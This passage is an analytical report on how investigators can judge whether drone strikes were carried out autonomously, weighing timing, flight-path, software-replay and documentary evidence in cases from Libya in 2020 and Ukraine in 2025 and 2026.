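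Sardianos and colleagues conclude that if the recorder takes part in the deception, no safeguard within one organisation is enough, and the best one can do is make false records contradict those held by other organisations. In a war, the other side often has the wreck, which can provide such evidence. If every weapon had a serial number in the treaty register, and a wreck with a registered number were found at the scene of an attack for which the user had no record, the omission would be plain. A missing serial number would be plain too. Kallenborn's forensic work and the sealed records would therefore support each other, although the side that presents the wreck could have moved it or filed off the number.

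All of these designs except Kallenborn's need the user's consent, and without a treaty no country is obliged to give it. Altmann regards political will as the main obstacle, and suggests that countries could begin voluntarily, with a trusted intermediary keeping the hashes. A country with nothing to hide might welcome a way to refute false accusations, but it might also not want to set a precedent for the next attack. The record of that attack could be embarrassing for reasons unrelated to autonomy, such as a crew knowingly hitting a bus.

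A refusal to release records is poor evidence of an autonomous engagement today. Armies keep most strike footage secret whether a person or the weapon chose the target, so a refusal is likely in both cases and the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The ratio would rise if a country had promised to produce its records and routinely did so. A refusal in one disputed case would then be unusual, and an investigator could reasonably give it some weight.

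## Timing and flight behaviour

When an army keeps its records secret and the explosion has destroyed those on the drone, investigators may still have video of the attack. A security camera, a phone or a second drone may have filmed the last seconds, and sometimes the attacking side publishes the footage. Analysts sometimes argue from such video that the drone reacted too quickly for a human to have been flying it, or moved in a way that only software would.

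### The shortest time a person needs

A pilot can't react to a truck until the picture arrives, and the drone can't react to the pilot until the command arrives. If a pilot chose the truck after it came into view, the time between its appearance and the drone's turn towards it must be at least

minimum time = video delay + recognition + decision + command delay

The decision here includes moving the stick or clicking on the target. The values below are assumptions. The "quick" pilot is already looking for trucks and has a fast radio link, while the "unhurried" one stops to think.

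| Part of the sum | Quick | Unhurried |
|---|---|---|
| Video delay | 0.05 s | 0.3 s |
| Recognition | 0.2 s | 1.5 s |
| Decision | 0.2 s | 3.0 s |
| Command delay | 0.05 s | 0.2 s |
| Total | 0.5 s | 5.0 s |

The quick total is close to the limit of what people can do. Most people take about a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on, even with nothing to recognise and no choice to make. If the pilot's signals went through a relay or a busy mobile network that added half a second each way, the quick total would rise to 1.5 seconds. A fast turn is therefore better evidence of autonomy when the link is slow, if the investigator knows which link the drone had.

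The V2U cruises at 60 km/h, or 16.7 metres per second, according to Militarnyi. If one flies straight at a truck that first comes into view at 200 metres, the approach takes 200 / 16.7 = 12 seconds. Even an unhurried pilot needs only five seconds, so a person could be flying it. Censor.NET's *Defence forces shot down Russian V2U UAV equipped with artificial intelligence* gives a speed of 60 to 100 km/h, and at 100 km/h the approach would still take 7.2 seconds. For the approach to last less than half a second, the truck would have to first appear within about 8 metres of the drone at 60 km/h, or about 14 metres at 100 km/h. The length of the approach will almost never rule out a pilot for a drone this slow.

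The timing of the turn is more informative. Suppose that a truck drives out from behind a barn and the drone banks towards it 0.3 seconds later. On the assumed values, no pilot could have seen the truck and responded in that time. An interval of one or two seconds would still make a pilot somewhat less likely, but a longer one is weak evidence either way, because software can be slow too. A detector may not reach its confidence threshold until the truck fills more of the picture, and a cautious developer may require several detections in a row before the drone turns.

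A very fast turn can also mean that the pilot was expecting the truck. A pilot who has watched the truck through a reconnaissance drone can start the turn before the truck leaves the barn's shadow. The calculation assumes that the pilot first saw the target through the attacking drone's camera, so investigators have to check whether they did.

Analysts also have to work out when the target became visible, which is hard in open country. On a camera with a 60-degree field of view and an image 1,280 pixels wide, a 6-metre truck seen from the side covers about 33 pixels at 200 metres and about 7 at 1 kilometre. An experienced pilot might well notice 7 pixels moving along a pale road, and a drone flying at 60 km/h takes 48 seconds to cover the 800 metres between those distances. An analyst who starts the clock at 200 metres could therefore be wrong by most of a minute, in an argument that depends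 on half a second. A barn or a tunnel mouth gives a much more precise starting point, though footage from the ground still doesn't show which way the drone's camera was facing.

Errors like these affect the likelihood ratio. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the drone appears to turn within half a second in 30 per cent of autonomous attacks, and in 1 per cent of attacks where a person chose the target, because the pilot was expecting it or the analyst mistimed it. The ratio is then 30, which would raise a 10 per cent prior probability of autonomy to 77 per cent. If poor footage raises the 1 per cent to 5 per cent, the ratio falls to 6 and the probability to 40 per cent.

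### Fast reactions after a human lock

A drone can react to a target's movements faster than any person could, even when a person chose the target. If a truck swerves after a pilot has locked onto it, the drone may swerve a tenth of a second later. Somebody who sees only that part of the attack will be right that a machine was steering, but may wrongly conclude that it also chose the truck.

Defence Blog's *Ukraine raises concerns over AI-powered “Lancet” drone* describes footage in which a Lancet's operator keeps an apparent rocket launcher inside a large square on the screen. A green border then appears around it with the message "target acquired", and the crosshair stays fixed on the vehicle until the strike. Without the first few seconds, the footage would be hard to distinguish from an attack in which the software had found the launcher by itself.

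The relevant interval therefore runs from the target's appearance to the lock. A turn marks the end of that interval only if the drone wasn't already following the target, and observers on the ground often can't tell whether it was.

### What a flight path can suggest

A change of course towards something that wasn't there at launch is probably the most useful behavioural sign of autonomy. If a V2U leaves its route to hit a truck that arrived half an hour after take-off, nobody can have loaded the truck's position beforehand. But a pilot with a working link could have made the same change. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes a cargo delivery system in which a group of drones flies computed routes without satellite navigation. One operator switches between them with a click and takes manual control only in the last minutes. In an attack flown this way,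 the operator's takeover would look like the drone detecting a target by itself.

The turn may also have nothing to do with a target. A drone that navigates by terrain images will change course when it matches a landmark and detects that the wind has pushed it off its route. V2Us may also turn to dodge interceptor drones, which the Russians had begun training them to do, according to a report from Beskrestnov relayed by Long War Journal. An investigator needs the planned route to show that any turn departed from it, and this usually means recovering a stored route from the wreck.

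One person can make several drones turn together in a way that looks like a group decision. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a Bloomberg article, describes a demonstration in Maryland by Auterion, a drone software company. An operator looked at an old British tank through the lead drone's camera, marked five patches of pixels on it and pressed a single button. Five quadcopters then flew the last 200 metres by themselves and struck the tank one after another, carrying chalk instead of explosives. A witness would have seen five drones turn on the tank with nobody steering them, although a person had chosen the tank and the five points of impact.

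According to Espreso, Beskrestnov has described V2U drones launched in stacks of seven or eight that monitor each other without direct radio links. If the drones in such a stack follow a leader, a pilot might need to steer only one of them. Drones flying the same route can also turn together because they have reached the same waypoint. A turn made by seven drones together therefore isn't seven separate pieces of evidence, since they may share a route, a program and a leader.

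Either a pilot or the drone's software could be searching for or choosing a target when a drone circles before an attack. Circling can also have other causes. Crews circle to get a better look or to wait for permission, planners can add a holding pattern to the route to let late drones catch up, and some autopilots circle when they lose the operator link. Circling also weakens any argument from timing, because one turn with a radius of 100 metres takes a V2U about 38 seconds at cruising speed, which is long enough for a pilot to pick a target without hurrying.

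Steering corrections can help to show whether a person or software was flying. In the simplest model of steering, a controller that responds late and corrects too strongly makes the aircraft swing from side to side, with a period of about four times the delay. A pilot with a combined reaction and link delay of 0.5 seconds would weave about every 2 seconds, while a tracker with a delay of 0.05 seconds would make small corrections about every 0.2 seconds. The pattern is less clear in real flights because a badly tuned tracker can also weave, gusts push a light aircraft about, and the flight controller smooths a pilot's clumsy inputs. Even if the corrections did show who was steering, they would not show who chose the target.

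### Seven V2Us over Velykyi Burluk

The best-known argument from behaviour concerns a group of V2Us in May 2025. In Bondar's account for CSIS, seven of them left a preplanned mission after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, formed a circle by themselves and then made coordinated attacks. Bondar concludes that this behaviour indicates autonomous target selection and group decision-making.

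Bondar links to an article on a Ukrainian news site, but the story very probably comes from Beskrestnov. Calibre Defence dates his report to 24 May and places the attack in Velykyi Burluk, a village in the Kharkiv region. Long War Journal adds that the vehicles stood near a branch of Nova Poshta, a Ukrainian parcel company, and that the people were at a nearby market. It says the drones "apparently" noticed them and decided to attack. Calibre Defence calls the event an "attempted strike", so it is unclear whether the drones hit anything they dived at.

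Neither of these two accounts, both from June 2025, mentions the most important detail in Bondar's, that the drones abandoned a planned mission. If the seven V2Us did leave their route for a crowd they happened to detect, preset coordinates are a poor explanation for their behaviour. If Velykyi Burluk was always their destination, the circle could have been a holding pattern over it. A stored route from one of the seven drones could show which happened, but none of the accounts cites one.

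People on the Russian side had their own reasons to send drones to the village. Ukrinform's *Russian Shahed drone attack destroys enterprise and administrative building in Velykyi Burluk* reports that two drones struck the village at about four in the morning on 22 May, two days before Beskrestnov's report, and that prosecutors provisionally identified them as Geran-2s. The market burned two months later. Balachuk (2025), in *Russians hit Velykyi Burluk in Kharkiv Oblast with drones*, describes a fire of about 500 square metres after an attack on the evening of 22 July, and Vialko, in *Market in flames*, identifies the weapon as a Shahed-type drone. Such drones normally fly to coordinates that a person has entered. The July attack can't show what happened in May, but it makes it harder to argue that a drone would dive at a market only by mistake.

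The modems weaken the claim further. The V2Us from this period that Ukrainian specialists examined carried modems, and the first reports of drones without them came about four months later. A pilot could have watched the market through one drone's camera and flown it there while the others followed, or several pilots could each have flown one. Beskrestnov assumed in May that the Russians were using these flights to train the drone's AI. Calibre Defence points out that this would work only if the drones returned or transmitted their information. If Beskrestnov was right, someone probably had a reason to receive the video, and a person watching the video can often intervene in the flight.

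None of this proves that a pilot flew the drones. Flying seven drones by hand through a Ukrainian mobile network would be awkward, and the V2U had the hardware to look for vehicles on its own. The coloured wings may have helped the drones keep their circle, but they would also help a ground crew tell the aircraft apart. On the published evidence, a piloted or preplanned attack explains the circle and the dives about as well as an autonomous one. Records from the mobile operator whose SIM cards the drones carried might better distinguish between these explanations, because they would clearly show whether the seven modems were uploading video from the village or had stopped sending before the drones arrived.

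The claim became firmer as it was repeated. In September 2025 Beskrestnov described the new V2Us with no modem to Mezha Media and, in the same statement, said that a drone had already attacked a crowd in a market. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, then described the drone as working without any communication channel and as having attacked people at markets. This implies that the drones at the market had no link. The entry probably refers to the May attack at Velykyi Burluk, in which case it attributes to that attack the hardware Beskrestnov described in September.

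A later interview makes the May claim look even weaker. Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026) paraphrases Beskrestnov as saying that Russia started to enable AI controls in the V2U "this year" (2026). The paraphrase may be imprecise, since he had been writing about the drone's AI since 2025. But if he meant that the AI began to carry out whole attacks only in 2026, a person must have had some part in the attack on Velykyi Burluk.

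### The Lancet and the Magura V7

In another case, specialists used a flight path to argue that a human was in control. In June 2025 ZALA, the manufacturer of the Lancet, announced that its drones had begun attacking the Magura V7, a Ukrainian uncrewed boat that carries two Sidewinder anti-aircraft missiles. Hitting a fast boat is difficult, and Bondar writes that the upgraded Lancet's reported abilities suggested a weapon in which AI plays the decisive part once an attack has begun.

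Ukrainian technical specialists who spoke to CSIS doubted that this had happened here. They thought the trajectory and manoeuvres in the available footage would be hard to reconcile with an algorithm deciding on its own, and that an operator had probably flown the final approach. The manufacturer's claims are consistent with operator control. www1.ru's *Дроны «Ланцет» впервые задействовали для уничтожения БЭК-камикадзе Magura V7* (2025) reports that the modernised Lancets received both jam-resistant communication channels and intelligent guidance. Either improvement could explain a hit on a boat, and the better link could do so without any autonomy. When ZALA (2025) reported further hits on uncrewed boats that September, it also cited the Lancet's operators on how well the weapon dealt with moving targets.

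The specialists' reading is plausible, but outsiders can't check it because Bondar doesn't report which manoeuvres persuaded the specialists, how they measured the path, or whether they compared it with Lancet attacks in which the guidance was known. Odd movements don't always come from a pilot. The Lancet that turned away from an armoured vehicle at the last moment and hit debris had already locked on. A tracker following a boat through waves and spray might also lose it and find it again, and the resulting movement could look much like a pilot's correction.

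Both sides of this disagreement were also discussing who steered the Lancet at the end of its flight. Bondar quotes a Lancet operator who switches on an AI feature called "Ira" during the final approach, after which it "takes over and does the job". An operator who uses it that way has already found the target, so even if the specialists were wrong and the software did guide the Lancet into the boat, a person had most likely still selected the boat. A Lancet destroys its camera when it explodes, so if the published footage came from that camera, somebody was receiving it and the link worked at least until the last frame. Footage from a second drone would establish only that someone else was watching.

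### Replaying the footage

Investigators who have recovered a drone's software can run a replay test as well as judging its flight path by eye. They feed the camera footage into the software frame by frame, record what it detects, which object it selects and when, and compare the results with the attack. If the drone hit a truck, and the software selects that truck just before the point at which the drone turned, the match supports an autonomous engagement.

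The strength of that match as evidence depends on what else was in view. Suppose there were five trucks, and in 90 of 100 replays with small changes in brightness and noise, the software picks the one the drone hit. If a pilot would have picked that truck one time in five, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5. If it was the nearest and largest, and a pilot would have picked it three times in four, the ratio is 1.2. With a single truck in an empty field, an investigator can learn almost nothing from the choice, though the moment of selection may still help.

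A mismatch can be more informative. If the software picks the struck truck in only 2 of the 100 replays, the ratio in the first example falls to 0.02 / 0.2, or 0.1, which is clear evidence against autonomy. The evidence would be even stronger if the software had no class for the object and never detected it at any distance.

The test requires the version of the program that the drone was running, and Espreso reports that the code in downed V2Us changes almost weekly. It also requires the same settings, since a slightly lower threshold could change which object the software detects and when. Finally, it requires the frames that the detector received. Clips from social media have usually lost detail through compression, and footage from the ground doesn't show the scene from the drone's position. Investigators could build a computer model of the scene and render the drone's view, but the result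 would depend partly on their guesses about light and camera angle.

A replay also becomes unreliable once the software makes a different choice from the one in the recording. If the software would have turned left where the drone turned right, the next frames show a view it would not have received. Testing beyond that point requires a simulator that updates the picture with each steering command.

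Even a perfect replay can't show that the software controlled the attack. A pilot and a detector may pick the same truck at nearly the same moment because it is the obvious target. The detector may also have been running during a piloted attack, drawing boxes on the pilot's screen, and the pilot might have chosen the truck because it had a box around it. The replay would then match the attack in every frame, although a person had chosen the target.

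## The Kargu-2 in Libya, 2020

The best-known claim of an autonomous engagement rests on a few sentences in the 548-page *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya*, which the panel's six experts sent to the UN Security Council in March 2021. The panel was investigating who was breaking the arms embargo on Libya, where Turkey was supporting the Government of National Accord (GNA) in Tripoli against the forces of the eastern commander Khalifa Haftar. One of the weapons it identified was the Kargu-2, a small quadcopter, made by the Turkish state-owned company STM, that attacks by diving at a target and exploding.

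### What the panel wrote and what it published

On 27 March 2020 the GNA's prime minister announced an offensive called Operation Peace Storm. Howitzers and rocket launchers supported the breakout from Tripoli, according to paragraph 63 of the report. Afterwards, the panel writes, unmanned combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as" the Kargu-2 and other loitering munitions "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating troops. The panel says the autonomous systems were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator, and calls this "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". It adds in paragraph 64 that the retreating units faced "continual harassment" from the combat aircraft and the autonomous systems.

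These passages contain separate claims about the weapon's presence, its capability, its programming and the harm it did, and some of these claims have much more published support than others.

| Subject | What the panel wrote | What it published in support | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | Turkey supplied the Kargu-2 to the GNA's side | An entry in a table of embargo violations, and annex 30, a one-page infographic | The identity of the crews |
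| Capability | The weapon could find and attack targets without a data link | No test of the drone or its software | A recognition model, a list of target classes or a bench test |
| Programming | The systems "were programmed" to attack this way | A footnote listing sources for the whole passage | Settings, link data or a mode log |
| Harm | Convoys and retreating troops came under attack | No attack that the passage attributes to a Kargu-2 alone | A dated engagement and a named casualty of this weapon |

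The evidence is strongest that the Kargu-2 was in Libya, and the panel needed nothing more to show that Turkey had broken the embargo. According to its table, the panel identified the transfer on 27 May 2020. The panel says its infographics provide the details and evidence of major violations, so annex 30 supports the embargo finding whichever mode the drone flew in. In both the annex and the table, the panel calls the Kargu-2 a "loitering munition" rather than a lethal autonomous weapons system.

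It is much harder to tell where the assertion about programming came from. One footnote covers the whole account of how the war changed, and it lists confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission in Libya, two publications by outside analysts, the panel's own analysis and commentary on social media. The sentence about programming has no note of its own, although a sentence about a Turkish jamming system at the end of the same paragraph has one citing a confidential source. A reader therefore can't tell whether the panel relied on a good source on the drones' mode, such as an officer who had watched crews set them up, or a poor one, such as somebody who had read STM's brochure.

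The panel said that it relied on corroborated evidence, and it may have had a well-placed informant. But it had few chances to check its evidence. Covid-19 restricted its travel, and the visit to Libya that it describes took place in late November 2020, months after Haftar's retreat. Turkey gave no detailed answers to its questions about arms deliveries.

The panel documented other attacks in the report far more fully. It published the death toll from the air strike on Tripoli's military academy on 4 January 2020, along with a technical report in which Libyan military engineers identified the missile from its fragments as a laser-guided Blue Arrow 7. It gave the date and approximate hour of the explosions that killed 17 civilians at Qasr Bin Ghashir that June, and admitted that its images were too poor to identify the weapon. The passages on the Kargu-2 give no such details and don't acknowledge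 any limits in the evidence.

### What the sentences can mean

The words "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" could describe the drone's standard software, which might allow any Kargu-2 to attack without a data link. They could also mean that crews had chosen such a setting for these flights, or that drones had actually attacked without a link. The wording fits all three readings because a drone that doesn't require a connection may still have one.

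Even an attack without a data link would not show who chose the target, since an operator could have locked onto it earlier. The best support in the text for an autonomous engagement is the phrase "fire, forget and find". "Fire and forget" usually describes a missile that steers itself to a target its crew has already picked, so the added "find" suggests a weapon that searches for a target after launch. But the panel used the phrase to describe a "capability", which the crew may not have used.

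The panel also grouped the Kargu-2 with aircraft that people fly remotely, such as the Turkish Bayraktar TB2. Paragraph 63 joins the two kinds of weapon with "or", so its sentence about the attacks would be true even if remotely piloted aircraft had carried out all of them. Paragraph 64 uses "and", so the panel probably did believe that both kinds were attacking the retreating troops. But the panel didn't break down the attacks by weapon, and neither paragraph connects a Kargu-2 to a particular truck or soldier.

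The "other loitering munitions" may have included one that fits the panel's description better than the Kargu-2 does. The same table of transfers to the GNA's side lists the Harpy, an Israeli munition that hunts radars, which the panel identified on 6 April 2020, seven weeks before it identified the Kargu-2. In paragraph 64, the panel credits the combat aircraft and autonomous systems with defeating Haftar's Pantsir S-1 air defence systems, which use radar. A Harpy that found a Pantsir's radar and dived on it would have engaged it autonomously without any image recognition. The panel does not report any Harpy launch, and a Harpy could not have found a supply truck that had no radar. Still, "lethal autonomous weapons systems" may not always refer to the Kargu-2.

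The GNA's crews had a reason to want drones that could attack without a link. Small Wars Journal's *Drone Losses Impact Turkey’s Fighting in Libya* notes that handheld anti-drone systems appeared in the April fighting, and the panel lists an anti-drone gun among the equipment that reached Haftar's forces. Such guns usually work by jamming. But the panel published no record of a Kargu-2 losing its link, before or after anyone had chosen a target. Small Wars Journal also reports that both sides used loitering munitions that month, so a wreck alone would not show which side had launched it.

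Many readers have misunderstood the passage on casualties. In paragraph 64, "These suffered significant casualties" refers to the Pantsir systems in the previous sentence, since the rest of the sentence describes how their crews tried to avoid jamming. The Verge's *Have autonomous robots started killing in war?* applied the phrase to Haftar's forces instead. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case in the ICRC's online casebook, reprints both the paragraph and the article, so students could catch the mistake. Some of Haftar's soldiers may well have died in these attacks, but Jack McDonald, a war studies lecturer at King's College London, pointed out that the fighting also involved long-range missiles and howitzers, which makes it hard to attribute any death to one weapon.

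### How the claim spread

The passage drew wide attention in May 2021, when New Scientist and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* reported on it. Zachary Kallenborn, who later proposed collecting downed drones to verify who had pulled the trigger, wrote the *Bulletin*'s article. In its opening words, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, he wrote that the Kargu-2 "may have" hunted down its targets. His most quoted sentence was also conditional. It begins "If anyone was killed in an autonomous attack" and calls such a death a likely historic first (quoted in WRVO, 2021, in an article from the American broadcaster NPR).

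Kallenborn told The New York Times for *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* (2021) that the drone had clearly been in the conflict, but that it was unclear whether its operators had let it select a target or whether it had harmed anyone while acting autonomously. He thought the UN report "heavily implies, but does not state" that it had. His wording seems fair for the idea that the weapon searches by itself, because the report uses the word "find", but too strong for the idea that it harmed anyone. Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations was more sceptical. She told the newspaper that the report didn't establish how independently the drone had acted, and that loitering munitions with some autonomy were nothing new.

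Several other accounts treated the incident as unconfirmed. Al-Monitor (2021) wrote that the drone was "likely used" and that the incident would be a debut for killer robots "if confirmed". bne IntelliNews' *Turkey ‘possibly behind world’s first battlefield killing by autonomous combat drone’* stated that the UN report did not establish that anyone had died or which mode the drone was operating in.

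Other articles often expressed the doubt in the text but left it out of the headline. Trimble's *UN*, in Aviation Week, said that a quadcopter in fully autonomous mode "may have attacked" retreating forces, but its headline stated that Turkish drones had attacked in autonomous mode. The NPR article appeared at Connecticut Public (2021) under a headline about a first battlefield killing, although its text notes that the UN report did not explicitly say the weapon had killed anyone.

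Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* opens by stating that a drone "that can select and engage targets on its own" attacked soldiers in Libya. The quoted words describe only what the drone could do, so the sentence would be true even if an operator had chosen every target. Under that headline, most people will think the drone chose them. The next lines qualify the claim with "if confirmed" and "may have".

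Other accounts expressed doubt about either the casualties or the drone's autonomy, but not both. Gizmodo left open whether anyone had died, but stated that the drone had hunted people "without its handlers' say-so". George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021) quotes Kallenborn as saying, "We don't know if the weapon was used autonomously to attack people", but its own text says the UN report found that the Kargu-2 contributed to casualties.

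Military Africa (2021) makes the strongest claim, that the drone hunted down and killed one of Haftar's soldiers without instructions. Nothing in the panel's two paragraphs is evidence of any specific death. Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye* has a question as its title, but it opens by saying that the UN reported a killing on 27 March 2020, which is only the day the prime minister announced the offensive. The French wording it quotes describes the weapons as being in a self-guiding "mode", where the English report has "capability". *New era of robot war may be underway unnoticed*, a column in The Daily Star, also attributes the quoted phrase "autonomous mode" to the panel, but the phrase does not occur in paragraphs 63 and 64.

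Some writers also removed the piloted aircraft from the panel's sentence. Slashdot's *Autonomous Drone Attacked Soldiers in Libya All on Its Own* reproduces a CNET article whose quotation skips from "remotely engaged by" to "lethal autonomous weapons systems" without marking the omission. *Response to report of killer robots in Libya*, by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, marks the cut with an ellipsis. Both versions turn a statement that piloted aircraft or autonomous weapons attacked the convoys into a statement that autonomous weapons did. The group also wrote that the UN report "has revealed" the use of autonomous weapons, which treats the panel's label as proof of what happened.

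The campaign's case for a treaty didn't depend on proof of an autonomous attack. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, one of the campaign's founders, argued in The New York Times that loitering munitions in general were eroding human control, and that argument would stand even if a person had chosen every target in Libya. The lawyer Hitoshi Nasu questioned the search for a first victim on legal grounds. In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), he argues that the legal question is whether the drone could tell fighters from civilians and spare people who were wounded or surrendering. This matters especially when the targets are retreating, and a commander is accountable whether or not the drone acted autonomously.

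### What Turkey denied

STM's advertising had made the story easy to believe. The company said the Kargu-2 drone could operate autonomously or manually, and that its onboard machine learning let it respond effectively to "stationary or mobile targets", such as vehicles and people.

STM did not respond to The New York Times before its article of 3 June 2021. Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reports that the company then rejected the claim. According to EurAsian Times, STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, told Nikkei Asia that an attack depends on "a manual operator pressing a button" and that the operator can cancel it at any time before the strike.

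The advertising and the denial may both be accurate if "autonomously" referred only to flying and following a locked target. If it meant that the software picks the vehicle or person, Güleryüz was describing only the manual mode. The operator's ability to cancel an attack is also weak evidence against the panel's claim, because cancelling requires a working link and the panel described a weapon that could attack without one.

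Ismail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, issued a broader denial. In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, he says that there is a clear procedure for giving the final order, that Turkish forces engage only targets they have determined with complete certainty, and that a person controls the drone's navigation to the target. He also concedes, "Technologically, we can put this capability on the field."

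Demir's assurance was about general procedure, so it doesn't establish what happened in any particular attack. The "final order" could be the order to launch, after which software might still choose the target. He was also speaking of the Turkish Armed Forces, while the panel described an offensive by the GNA's forces with Turkish advisers. If Libyan crews flew the drones, Turkish procedure may not have applied to them. A recording from an operator's console showing a person locking onto a target would have been much better evidence, though only for that attack. It would also have confirmed that the Kargu-2 was in Libya, which the panel had called a breach of the embargo.

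Turkey and STM had good reasons to deny autonomous attacks whether or not any had taken place, so their denials are weak evidence either way, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. Nor are the denials a sign that the two were hiding something. Demir's concession has some value because it goes against his interest, but it supports only the claim that the weapon could select targets.

### Why witnesses could not have settled it

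Arthur Holland Michel, who studies military drones, distrusted the advertising and the denials about equally. In *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), he wrote that it is "impossible to say" whether the strike had crossed the threshold to autonomous warfare. People watching from the ground could hardly have known whether the drones had a link to an operator, because "an autonomous drone looks just like a non-autonomous one." Kallenborn made the same point to The Verge.

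This affects how strongly the panel's sentence supports the claim of an autonomous attack. A survivor from one of the convoys could have described a quadcopter diving at a truck, but not the mode it was in. If the panel had evidence about the programming, it most likely came from the side that launched the drones or from a recovered drone. Otherwise the panel inferred the programming from the type of weapon. The panel did not describe any attack in enough detail to support an argument from timing.

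Holland Michel also expected that the drone's internal parts would not always show clearly what it could do. He guessed that the Kargu-2 could probably tell people from cars and buildings, but could not weigh objectives or apply the law of war. Because crews had still "programmed" the mission, which he counted as a form of human control, he concluded that the drones were "probably not quite killer robots". That description may suit the weapon, but how to classify an attack depends on what the crews programmed. If they programmed only a type of target and the software picked the truck, the weapon selected its target, however limited its abilities were.

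### The case in 2025 and 2026

Later accounts have treated Libya inconsistently. A research group at Utrecht University, writing as Russia invaded Ukraine, correctly noted that the UN report did not make clear which mode the drone was operating in. The group then asked which munition killed the combatants, although the panel's two paragraphs do not report any deaths.

STM is again promoting the Kargu as autonomous. In a 2025 company press release, Güleryüz, who had stressed the operator's button in 2021, called a newer version "fully autonomous". This version has a seeker that detects radio transmissions, and STM had tested it against FPV drones. The company has since sold the drone to a European member of NATO. The press release can't show how crews used the camera-guided Kargu-2 in 2020.

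By 2026, some coverage no longer counted the Libyan case. New Scientist, which had helped to make that case famous, ran an article on 10 June about a Ukrainian test, and Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) has the same headline. In August, Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) said the test, if confirmed, would be the "first publicly reported use" of such weapons against people in combat. Taken literally, that is wrong, since newspapers around the world had reported a possible use in Libya five years earlier. One can reasonably leave Libya off a list of confirmed cases, but the Ukrainian test was also unconfirmed.

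These newer claims concern Ukraine, so they add nothing to the evidence about Libya. The AI Incident Database still files the Kargu-2 case under a title with the word "Allegedly". It lists four reports, including Kallenborn's article, NPR's and The New York Times'. Those three all draw on the same UN passage, so together they are no stronger as evidence than the passage itself. To learn more, an investigator would need the panel's confidential sources, the crews or their records, or a Kargu-2 recovered from the fighting whose memory is still readable.

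## The Molniya strike in Zaporizhzhia, July 2026

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone flying towards a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering below. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. Seven weeks later The New York Times published the findings of Ukrainian investigators, who believe that people sent the drone to the gas station and left its software to choose what to hit there. The evidence is far better than in the Libyan case, because this attack has a date, a place, named victims and wreckage with readable software. But the attack is harder to classify than the headlines suggest, because the drone never reached the station.

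### The weeks before the attack

According to Meduza, Ukraine says Russia had been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. sUAS News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026) reports that Ukrainian crews first intercepted the new Molniyas in late June. Russian forces typically launched up to ten of them at various times of day, and preliminary data suggested that a drone brigade called Varyag was responsible.

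On 1 July the radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov published pictures of a Molniya drone that had struck a target in Ukraine with only a camera and a computer on board. ZN.UA (2026) quoted him as saying that target search, navigation and attack would soon be fully autonomous. Two days later, according to DSnews (2026), he presented a picture of "the autonomous version" of the Molniya and said that Russia had begun to use it on a mass scale in Zaporizhzhia. On both days he described hardware and did not mention anyone having read the software, though he may have known more than he published. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* pointed out that no independent laboratory had publicly confirmed even which chip the drone carried.

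Beskrestnov also warned that a drone detector would no longer save anyone. The warning was sound however the drone chose its targets, because a detector that relies on radio signals can't detect a drone that emits none.

Gas stations were already under attack from other weapons. According to ZN.UA, Beskrestnov said Russia had begun burning them on a mass scale with Shaheds, which normally fly to preset coordinates. UNN reported strikes on several stations in Zaporizhzhia on the morning of 6 July. Another attack on a station in the city on 9 July killed one person and injured three, according to DSnews, which did not name the weapon. Evidently someone on the Russian side, not the Molniya's software, had chosen gas stations as a type of target.

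Reports from the day of the fatal attack differ from the later account. In the afternoon, KP.UA (2026) reported the emergency service's count of one woman dead and at least ten people injured. Shpodareva (2026) reported that by evening the count was two dead and nine injured, and that Ivan Fedorov, the head of the regional administration, had said a drone hit the grounds of the gas station. The wall of an apartment building isn't obviously part of those grounds. The building may be so close to the station that Fedorov didn't distinguish them, or more than one drone may have hit the area, since the emergency service wrote of "strikes" by drones. None of these three reports identifies the weapon as a Molniya, so the link between the three deaths and an AI-guided drone depends on the later investigation.

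### What each finding added

| Finding | Where it comes from | What it adds | Explanations that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin module | Two largely intact drones and other wreckage | The drone could run navigation or recognition software | A pilot, a stored destination, or selection by software |
| No antennas | Molniyas that struck the city, and similar wreckage from before 6 July | A pilot using radio becomes unlikely | Fibre, a hidden antenna, a stored destination, or selection by software |
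| No radio signals | The group of about six drones that included the fatal one | Evidence about the fatal flight itself | Fibre, an undetected signal, a stored destination, or selection by software |
| Terrain images | One or more recovered modules | The drone could find its way without a pilot or satellites | A stored destination, or selection by software |
| Code with target classes | One or more recovered modules | The software could look for an object to attack | Selection by software, if that code was in control on this flight |

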